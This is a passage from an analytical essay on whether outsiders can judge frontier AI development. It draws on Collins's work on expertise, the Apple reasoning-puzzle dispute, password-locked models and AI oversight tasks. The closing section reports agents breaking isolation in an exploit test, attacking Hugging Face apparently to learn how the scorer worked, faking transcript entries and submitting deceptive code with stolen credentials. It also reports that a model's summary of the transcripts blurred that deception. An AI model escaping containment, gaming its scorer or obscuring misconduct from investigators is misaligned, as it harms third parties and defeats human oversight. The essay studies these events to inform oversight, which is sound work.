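The agents failed because of poor judgement. They started with ideas similar to the human authors' but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the second project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper claiming that no detector of the intended kind would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, along with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, after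 spending its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. They also released the reviews, along with the logs for the project that is now public, so others can check their interpretation.

The result is less discouraging for outsiders than it looks. The agents lacked research taste, especially a sense of when to give up on an idea. The people who had it worked at universities and UK AISI, and none of them needed experience of a frontier training run to see what was wrong. For research of this size, an academic with an agent may have both the engineering skill and the judgement needed. We can't tell from either project whether the same would be true of a run on thousands of chips.

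### Knowledge that a group holds

Harry Collins doubts that language models can acquire the knowledge of a research community at its frontier. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) start from an episode in gravitational-wave physics, in which Collins sent some physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the field's standard detectors. The paper looked entirely professional, but the physicists decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they thought the time for attacks on relativity had passed. Collins and Thorne call the knowledge behind this judgment collective tacit knowledge, and they argue that scientists acquire it mainly by talking in small groups of experts.

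Language models learn from writing, which lags behind what experts tell each other. On this account, a model answers badly while experts are still discussing a question, and well once they have settled their disagreements and published the outcome. An agent that had learned only from public text would then lack current frontier know-how for the same reason an academic does.

Collins and Thorne support the argument with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box and reveals a goat. The contestant should switch, because the remaining box has a two-thirds chance of holding the car. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a version set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 models they tested recommended switching. All ten people whose answers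 they counted considered that the contestant might want the goat.

The test is too weak to support the argument. Six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT, all 20 are now old, and Collins and Thorne left out four of the 14 human replies, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original puzzle. Most importantly, the usefulness of goats is common knowledge, so the puzzle tests whether a model notices a hint, not whether it has the private understanding of a small group. Collins and Thorne also predict that models will soon solve the puzzle because people will have written about it, so a later success would not count against their argument. They accept that better design and training also improve models. Testing each new generation on unpublished puzzles would help to show whether models improve for that reason or because people have written about the puzzles.

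In a later and more relevant test, reported in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up a supposed detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two of the models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that such a heavy system would produce a signal too low in frequency for the detector to pick up. An expert would have objected immediately. But the prompt asked for a finished article rather than a check of the claim, so the models may have failed partly because they were following instructions.

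Philosophers disagree about whether a model can have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can. She uses Martin Davies's definition, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour, but does not store the rule as a statement. Her evidence includes an experiment in which researchers changed the Eiffel Tower's location in a model's internal record from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that a visitor walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding wrote before Collins and Thorne, and both views could be right, because a model might have learned the rules of physics without sharing a group's sense of what to ignore. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, agree with Collins and Thorne about collective knowledge, but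 they argue by analogy with a type of computer memory and report no new test of language models.

According to Collins and Thorne, the main obstacle for language models is that nobody includes them in experts' conversations. This may no longer be true inside an AI company, where a developer can let its agents read employees' emails and messages, along with code reviews and notes on experiments. Collins and Thorne count such emails and messages as conversation when the colleagues know each other. They think a model placed in such a group would still lack the general scientific apprenticeship its members had been through. Even so, it would have had access to far more of the experts' conversation than an agent an outsider can rent.

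### Who has the best agents

Anthropic says that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But an increase of that size is unlikely to come from the ratings alone.

If agents do a quarter of the work, they also leave a detailed record of it, including the failures, and that record is valuable training data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks, collect records of agents attempting them, and train a base model on those records so that it acquires the skill. Academics can do this with invented tasks, but a frontier developer can use records of its real work, and its next agent may then acquire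 knowledge that no employee ever wrote down.

Customers will not necessarily get that agent. Anthropic deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model. Outsiders may also hear little about how developers use their own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' testing and safety.

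Open-weight models limit this control, since nobody can withdraw a skill from a model people have already downloaded. But in March 2026 the open models were well behind on PostTrainBench, where GLM-5 scored 13.9% and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3%, compared with 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both open models scored lower than the base models did when given a few worked examples.

A regulator who rents a developer's agent to check that developer's claims also risks being misled, because whoever configures a model can change its answers without the user noticing. Collins and colleagues gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and the researchers did no retraining. The altered version gave fluent answers to questions about a basic constant of physics, but two physicists marked them 0 or 1 out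 of ten. The ordinary version got between 6 and 10 for the same questions. There is no evidence that a developer has done this to a regulator, and regulators could detect it more easily by comparing agents from rival companies.

AI agents have so far lowered the cost barrier more than the other two, tacit knowledge and secrecy. They replace some of the engineers an outsider could not afford, but the outsider still needs chips for a large run. Agents can help with tacit knowledge where there are records to learn from. They don't reduce secrecy, and they give developers a new reason for it, because a competitor can now train an agent on logs that were once only an archive.

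### If the developers' own staff lose the skill

Engineers who hand their work to agents may stop learning from it. Chuma and colleagues cite two studies from other kinds of work. In one, experienced doctors who had routinely used AI for a few months found fewer growths when they did colonoscopies without it. In the other, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it unaided. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) raises the same worry about scientists, especially young ones whose judgement is still forming. Nobody appears to have measured this effect among engineers at frontier developers, who may be learning other things by supervising agents.

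Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people in mathematics who obtain a result from an AI system often cannot answer questions about it or give a talk on it. An outsider whose AI agent has trained a model could be in the same position, and so could a developer's own engineer.

This would undermine the case for deference, which is that regulators should trust developers because their staff have done the work. AI companies may soon employ engineers who have never rescued a failing run by hand, just as weapons laboratories had to train new designers who would never see a nuclear test. Those engineers would still have more logs and computing power than a regulator. But if they knew about a run mainly from an agent's report, a regulator with the same report and logs could question the report almost as well.

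## Whether one must have trained a model to judge one

A regulator can question a developer's report without repeating the work it describes. According to the argument's first premise, she needs know-how about training and elicitation to do this competently. Practitioners often assume that people get such know-how only by training models, but sports coaches and literary critics judge work they may be unable to do themselves. Harry Collins and Robert Evans have tried to explain what such people know and to test whether they know it.

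### Fluency without practice

In 2002 Collins and Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building a detector or training a model. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of the field without the ability to do the work, and a person gains it from long conversation with practitioners. Their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) included the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone with the greatest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that involves only language.

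This fluency includes tacit knowledge that a reader of journals would miss. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, give the example of a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the physicist who had claimed the first detections of gravitational waves. The paper linked his old detections to bursts of gamma rays. Specialists ignored it, but someone who found it in a library could not have known that.

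Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, shows how far interactional expertise can go. LIGO was an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the light in the detector and which the full-size machine would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration might bring new sources of noise. He expected these to be "technical" problems, which hard work would solve, rather than fundamental ones.

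When a developer's claim rests on small experiments, a regulator could similarly ask what the large run will include that the small ones never tried. Collins had never built a detector, but he was drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist. Asking the question did not tell him the answer. He later wrote that his opinion had no practical consequences, and that the decision belonged to the scientists who had to take responsibility for it. LIGO reached its design sensitivity a few years later, so Barish's judgement held up.

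Practitioners depend on interactional expertise too. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, notes that each gravitational-wave physicist does only one or two specialised jobs and has to coordinate with everyone else by talking. The same must be true at a frontier developer. The engineer who writes the dataloader has probably never designed rewards for reinforcement learning, but she may sit in a meeting to choose between two reward designs. If people could judge only the kinds of work they had done themselves, the company could hardly manage its own training run.

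Managers are a stronger example. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, mentions Gary Sanders, who was project manager of LIGO and later of a giant telescope, and made technical decisions in both jobs without doing the physical work. But Sanders came to LIGO with experience in a neighbouring field, and such experience may account for much of what looks like fluency gained by talking.

### Passing for an expert

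To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of whether a questioner can tell a computer from a person. In their version, a judge questions a member of a group and someone pretending to be one. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has mastered the group's language.

Collins took the test himself, and *Nature* reported the result in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist from the field answered by email through an intermediary. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

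The result is impressive, but the rules helped Collins. They excluded mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. He had also been talking to these physicists for decades, including about ten years of intense contact.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), by Collins, Evans, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall, describes tests of whole groups. Colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and vice versa. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, pretended to have it, and vice versa. The researchers expected success to depend on whose conversation the pretenders had lived among. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, but few people spend much time with those who have perfect pitch. As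 expected, judges could not distinguish pretenders who had lived among the group they imitated from its real members, but they could distinguish the others.

The largest reported difference came from a later test, in which blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time and sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. In one game, a sighted judge asked how accurately a person could see whether a tennis ball had touched the line. The blind pretender replied that players are not usually level with the line, and that nobody could see a gap of one millimetre. Collins and Evans (2016) say in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that they set up this experiment to find where the strong hypothesis failed, and were surprised that it did not. The blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood, so the judges were limited to questions about adult life.

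These early games left some room for doubt because judges wrote their own questions, some harder than others, and one person could take several roles even though the analysis treated the results as independent. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) changed both. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they crossed a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Judges read the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine.

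Arsal and colleagues measured how well judges could tell real from fake with a statistic called *d*′. In its simplest form,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of genuine descriptions a judge accepts, *F* is the share of fake ones she accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A judge who accepts 84% of the genuine descriptions and 16% of the fakes has a *d*′ of about 2. One who accepts 84% of both has a *d*′ of zero, because she is merely trusting. Some of the judges were sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and who are in roughly a regulator's position, since they work professionally with an experience they do not share. The researchers concluded that people can acquire the relevant tacit knowledge through immersion.

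These tests show that people can learn to talk like a group they don't belong to, but none required a technical judgement that later proved right or wrong. A regulator needs to notice when an engineer's claim is false, which may be easier or harder than passing for an engineer.

### The case for practice

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Collins was wrong in principle, and held that nobody could understand a practice without mastering it. With his brother Stuart, he had described five stages in learning a skill, from the novice who follows rules to the expert who sees what to do without them. On this view, people reach the higher stages by doing the activity and living with the results, and cannot get there by talking about it instead.

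Much of their dispute concerned Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins took her as evidence that a person can learn about activities from conversation alone. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, and could build on that. Collins answered by separating the group from the individual. A language of tennis would not exist if nobody played tennis, but once players have created it, someone who has never held a racket can learn it.

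The part of this dispute about bodies has little bearing on AI, because an engineer on a training run mostly looks at plots on a screen, and an outsider can look at the same plots. The claim about stages is more relevant. Someone who has chosen restart points on many failing runs, and seen how each choice turned out, may notice trouble in a loss curve that someone who can only talk fluently about training would miss unless it was pointed out.

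Ribeiro, who had helped run the early imitation games, later became a critic. In *The Value of Practice* (2016), he and Francisco Lima objected that there was no example of anyone gaining interactional expertise purely by talking. Collins himself had visited all the gravitational-wave sites. They argued that what people understand depends on whether they have only heard about a practice, watched it up close or taken part. Ribeiro's fieldwork supported this, since trainees said seeing their future workplace had helped them.

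Collins and Evans replied that seeing a practice can be helpful without being necessary, and gave the example of TAMA, a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed light scattered from the walls of the tube that carried the laser beam. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because shaking the tube did not affect the output. Collins later repeated this to Sanders, who changed his mind. Collins can no longer remember whether he shook the tube himself, but he argues that it makes no difference, because a description was enough for Sanders.

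A description was enough for Sanders because he already knew what a beam tube did. Ribeiro and Lima's objection is a problem for the strong hypothesis but only a small one for oversight, since a regulator could in principle watch engineers at work as well as talk to them. The objection applies more strongly to an inspector who sees only documents.

In *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of *Rethinking Expertise*, the reviewer thought that a mathematical problem would have exposed Collins at once. A gravitational-wave physicist confirmed to the reviewer that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer would also rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. The physicist would know how to handle data and instruments in general. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, experience from one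 field applied to another.

Alan Sokal, a physicist and well-known critic of the sociology of science, was impressed by Collins's performance too. But according to Collins's *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Sokal told *Nature* that a sociologist who wanted to explain how culture shapes scientific theories would need to know the field almost as well as its researchers.

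The reviewer is probably right about refereeing, and this weakens the first premise more than Collins's argument. The best outside judge of a frontier run may be an academic who has never worked on one but has trained many small models and talked at length with people who train large ones. Training small models gives her referred expertise, and the conversations give her some interactional expertise.

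### Conversation under secrecy

Collins learned the language of gravitational-wave physics under very good conditions. The physicists had little to lose by talking to him, and he went to most of the field's conferences around the world, emailed physicists continually and could argue with the project's director.

Employees of frontier developers generally have to keep their employer's secrets. They can discuss published methods with outsiders, but not the current data mixture or why the last run failed. Visiting their offices might not help either, since employees could be as guarded with visitors as the laser builders were.

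An outsider can still learn much of the language of model training from academics, former employees, and open projects whose engineers discuss their failures in public. She would then understand why a team might change its learning-rate schedule late in a run, but not know whether a particular company had done so. She would mostly lack facts, which records could supply. The exception is anything that only the leading companies have discovered, which the public language may not even have a word for.

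Collins and Evans also suspect that a person's fluency fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with practitioners. This would happen quickly in AI, where a method can become standard within a year. In *The Face-to-Face Principle*, Collins, Evans and colleagues add that people have to meet in person to build the common language and trust on which remote communication depends. They call their argument partly theoretical and accept exceptions, but it suggests that quarterly video calls would not keep a regulator fluent.

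Confidentiality need not exclude everyone outside the company. Nuclear weapons designers spoke to MacKenzie and Spinardi about the role of judgement in their work without handing over designs, and an official with a legal duty of secrecy could be told much more than the two sociologists were. Confidentiality keeps engineers from sharing what they could otherwise explain, and a government can give them permission to share it.

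### What each task of oversight needs

"Judging frontier AI" covers several different jobs. The first premise is much more plausible for some than for others.

| Task | Know-how about training | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule | Enough fluency to see how the rule could misfire | Law, and the harm the rule is meant to prevent |
| Testing a finished model | Little, but practice in elicitation | The subject of the test, measurement |
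| Checking a safety argument | Fluency, and more where the argument concerns training | Statistics, logic |
| Investigating an accident | Depends on the cause | Forensics, interviewing, computer security |
| Forecasting | Less than access to recent results | Forecasting methods, economics |
| Judging whether a precaution was feasible | The most | Costs, and the practices of rival firms |

Someone writing a rule needs to know what the terms mean and how companies might respond. For example, the European Union's compute threshold depends on a quantity anyone can estimate from a model's size and its number of training tokens. An adviser fluent in the subject could learn from public reports that developers now get much of their improvement from work after the main run, and would warn that a threshold set with pre-training in mind may miss some capable models. How much risk the public should bear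 is a separate question, and engineers have no special authority over it.

A tester has to elicit a model's capabilities, which takes practice but not experience of training models. The tester must also recognise dangerous answers. If a model gives instructions for growing a virus, a virologist is better able than a machine-learning engineer to judge whether they would work. Developers often lack such knowledge and have to hire people who have it.

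A safety argument sets out why a system should be safe enough for a particular use. Some of its steps are ordinary statistics. Suppose a developer reports that its model never did anything dangerous in *n* tests. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which gives roughly *p* = 3 / *n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day in similar circumstances, that would mean about 3,000 failures daily. A statistician can point this out without knowing what a learning rate is. She would need help if the developer claimed that its training method removes a dangerous tendency instead of teaching the model to hide it.

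Accident investigators have often come from outside the organisation they investigate. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission, though he had never worked on rockets. He showed on television that the rubber in the shuttle's seals lost its springiness in iced water, after a fellow commissioner had prompted him to think about cold. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Feynman could discover this disagreement because he could question the engineers directly, and an investigator of an AI accident could do the same. She would need a security specialist more than someone who had trained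 a model if the cause was a badly set permission, but she would need an engineer if it was a bug like the one that spoiled SmolLM3's first trillion tokens.

Forecasters do not clearly benefit from hands-on experience. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley academic who had helped create a difficult mathematics test for language models, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score by June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and the actual figure was 50.3%. Steinhardt had been surprised by how optimistic the same forecasters were about 2025, so his knowledge of the field had made him more cautious than they were. The best score came from Google, whose staff would have known about it some time before it was public. Their advantage came from seeing the results early, and a regulator entitled to see internal test scores would share it.

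The premise is strongest when someone has to decide whether a precaution was feasible. A developer might say that filtering its training data more strictly would have ruined the model, or that stopping to investigate a spike would have delayed the run by a month. To assess these claims, an outsider has to imagine a run that never took place, and an engineer who has managed similar runs will be much better at this.

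American car makers made such a claim about the exhaust limits that Congress set in 1970 for 1975 cars. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had never built a car, refused them more time because it believed catalytic converters would work. In 1973 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not adequately supported this prediction and told it to reconsider. The makers got an extra year with weaker interim limits, and most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. The agency was largely right that the converters would work, but it could not show that the makers could meet the original deadline. An AI regulator can similarly look at what rival developers do, or pay an open laboratory to try a precaution on a smaller run, but it will often remain uncertain how much delay or lost performance the precaution would have caused.

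### When failure may be the tester's fault

Outsiders who do their own experiments also face objections that may be correct. If academics report that a model cannot do something, its defenders may say that they elicited the ability badly. Academics who find a fault in a small model may be told that it will disappear in a larger one.

Collins met a version of this problem early in his career. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalls that anyone could tell when a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, but nobody could tell whether a gravitational-wave detector worked. Weber's detector seemed to register waves while his rivals' detectors did not, and physicists disagreed about whether there were any waves strong enough to detect. They couldn't tell which detector was good without knowing whether such waves existed, and they needed a good detector to find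 that out, a circle known as the experimenter's regress.

Physicists eventually escaped the circle in other ways. They persuaded one another that Weber had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. They also calibrated the detectors, as Collins describes in *Changing Order*, by feeding in pulses of known energy to see how well each one registered them. Weber's did worse, but he could reply that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the artificial pulses. Calibration therefore works only if people agree that the artificial signal resembles the real one.

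In tests of AI models, the regress affects failures more than successes, because most testing mistakes lower a model's score. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is therefore hard to dismiss, even when it comes from an academic, but an academic who reports that a model can't do something has to defend her method.

The complaint that a model is too small has also been tested. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by independent and academic researchers, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried eleven of these tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with up to about five times the compute used for the largest models in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four of the eleven tasks, while on six it fell at first and then recovered.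 Someone who had dismissed all eleven findings as products of small models would have been wrong about four, and the contest's organisers could not have known which four without access to a larger model.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. They used a simulator to check every move.

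One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *N* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

2^*N* − 1

moves, or 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. Another was a river crossing, in which *N* pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

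On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. On moderately hard ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less working, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit, and many newspapers and commentators took this to mean that they could not really reason.

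Alex Lawsen, who worked for a grant-making foundation, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as its first author. He later said that he had written it as a joke and that it contained errors. Two of its objections were still serious.

The first objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked the models down for failing to find one. The objection was correct, but it did not explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

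Lawsen's second objection was that the models ran out of tokens. Apple allowed up to 64,000. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, that is enough for 6,400 moves, which covers 12 discs but not 13. Some models also wrote that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, the models he tried produced one. This was a weaker test than it sounds, because many textbooks contain such programs. The token limit also cannot explain why models already failed at around ten discs.

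Length can also cause failure because small error rates compound. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all 1,023 moves right with probability *p*^1023. For *p* = 0.999 this is about 36%, and for *p* = 0.99 it is about 1 in 30,000. A model could therefore have learned the method and still score close to zero, as might a person writing out a thousand moves by hand.

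Later experiments distinguished between some of these explanations. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. On river crossings that had a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But crossings that large can be solved only with a boat that holds at least four people, which allows a simple repeating pattern, so they may be easier than Apple's small ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at about eight discs even when they could work through the puzzle in stages, so the token limit was not the whole explanation.

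Akshit Sinha and colleagues then isolated the effect of task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025). They gave models the plan and the facts they needed, and counted how many steps the models could carry out. Ordinary models became less accurate as they went on, partly because their earlier mistakes led to more. Reasoning models were much less prone to this, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one go. In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They told a small model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and took a vote among repeated answers to catch mistakes.

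Apple was wrong about the large river crossings but right that the models it tested failed at moderately long versions of the Tower of Hanoi. Its claim of a fundamental limit now looks weak, at least for systems that can break up the work. Someone who thinks real reasoning means solving the puzzle unaided, in a single answer, could still say that the million-step system does not count. More scores would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what "reasoning" should mean.

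Nobody in this dispute needed experience of a frontier training run to find the mistakes. They could identify the impossible crossings with old mathematics, and the token limit with arithmetic and by reading transcripts. Apple's researchers set impossible puzzles even though their company trains its own language models. Inside knowledge might have helped explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, since that may depend on how developers rewarded short answers in training.

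### When the dismissal is fair

A critic can fairly dismiss a negative result if she can name the fault and predict the result of correcting it. Lawsen's point about impossible crossings passes this test, because anyone could remove them and run the models again. The complaint "You didn't elicit it properly" fails if the critic doesn't say what proper elicitation would involve, because a model's defenders could make it about any negative result.

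A critic should also apply the same standard to results she likes. Collins noticed that his fellow sociologists sometimes called a scientific controversy open and sometimes closed, depending on which suited their politics. He also noticed that the tobacco industry had claimed scientists disagreed when they largely did not. A developer is similarly tempted to blame the harness for a low score on reasoning but accept a low score on hacking. A developer who wants a better harness before believing the reasoning score should want one before believing the hacking score too.

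Calibration can help here too. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. An academic whose method recovers hidden abilities like these has some evidence that a low score elsewhere reflects the model rather than the method. Weber's reply still applies, because an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that nobody has yet found how to use.

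The two sides in a dispute about elicitation could agree on a harness, a token budget and a set of solvable problems before anyone sees a score. Each side could also nominate a team to try to raise the score. If the team the developer chose also fails to raise it, the developer can no longer blame the academics' lack of skill.

Disputes about model size are harder for outsiders to settle because the developer has the larger model. If the developer says that a fault disappears at full scale, it can run the critic's test on the larger model and publish the transcripts, or let the critic do so. If the developer refuses, a regulator can't assume that the fault persists in the larger model, but has no reason to accept that it disappears.

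## How regulators and academics can gain the knowledge

The argument's fourth premise is that regulators and academics neither train frontier models nor work beside the people who do. This depends on employment and access to workplaces, which governments and companies can change, and some have tried to since 2023. Each approach they have tried transfers some kinds of know-how better than others. Most also leave outsiders dependent on the developer for something, such as money, access or a sense of what matters.

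### Hiring from the laboratories

A government can get know-how most quickly by hiring people who already have it. Britain has gone furthest in this. UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, much of it an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke nearly that much per day the same year, though few researchers get such offers.

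The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with about $10 million. In 2024 it appointed Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Federal rules cap most specialists' salaries at a little under $200,000. The institute's first director left in February 2025, and in June the government renamed it and changed its purpose. An institute this small loses much of its know-how when a few people leave.

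The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff by 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. It has legal power over developers, whereas UK AISI and CAISI test models with the developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary.

A recruit brings the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as a feel for when a result looks wrong, but her confidentiality agreement usually keeps her from sharing what her former employer keeps secret. Irving, Leung and Christiano also came mainly from work on safety and governance, not from keeping huge pre-training runs going. Lacking that experience is no great handicap for an institute that tests finished models, but it would be if a developer claimed that a precaution during training was not feasible.

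A recruit is less independent if she still holds shares in her old employer or hopes to go back. A government can make her sell the shares, but this will deter people who have been paid largely in shares.

### Secondments

A secondment lends someone to another organisation for a few months or years. Von Knebel gives examples from outside AI. Britain's civil service borrows finance specialists from companies, Singapore sends its civil servants to private firms, and Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service.

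What the regulator learns depends on who is lent to whom. An engineer lent to a ministry can answer questions, but her new colleagues never see her working on a run. An official lent to a developer can watch engineers decide when to restart and when to wait. She may pick up ostensive knowledge, and perhaps habits whose importance the engineers do not recognize. No government appears to have placed an official in a frontier training team. The sapphire physicists needed two working visits a year apart to pass on a single technique, so a short secondment would have to focus on something equally narrow.

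The evidence on regulators' independence is mixed. Von Knebel cites research in which commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office. Other studies suggest that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, presumably because they knew their subject. If so, officials who want industry jobs have a reason to learn the technology well and less reason to be lenient.

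### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of outsiders working inside a frontier developer followed an accident. In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

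In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both non-profits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI beforehand, one of which OpenAI added. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

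Wijk and colleagues got better evidence because they kept asking about it. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. That search could miss agents that contributed in other ways. After the investigators noted the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its writer. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. On the return visit they also learned that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was part of an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a stage in a joint project.

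With these records, they could reconstruct how the agents organised themselves. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They also found that agents had faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale.

The investigators had to take some of OpenAI's claims on trust. OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they could not search OpenAI's systems to check. They also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had never intended to release the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents. The investigators could not use this model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer could either. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the model, and limited the report to thirty direct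 quotations from the agents' private reasoning.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's account of the incident did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that Sol lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

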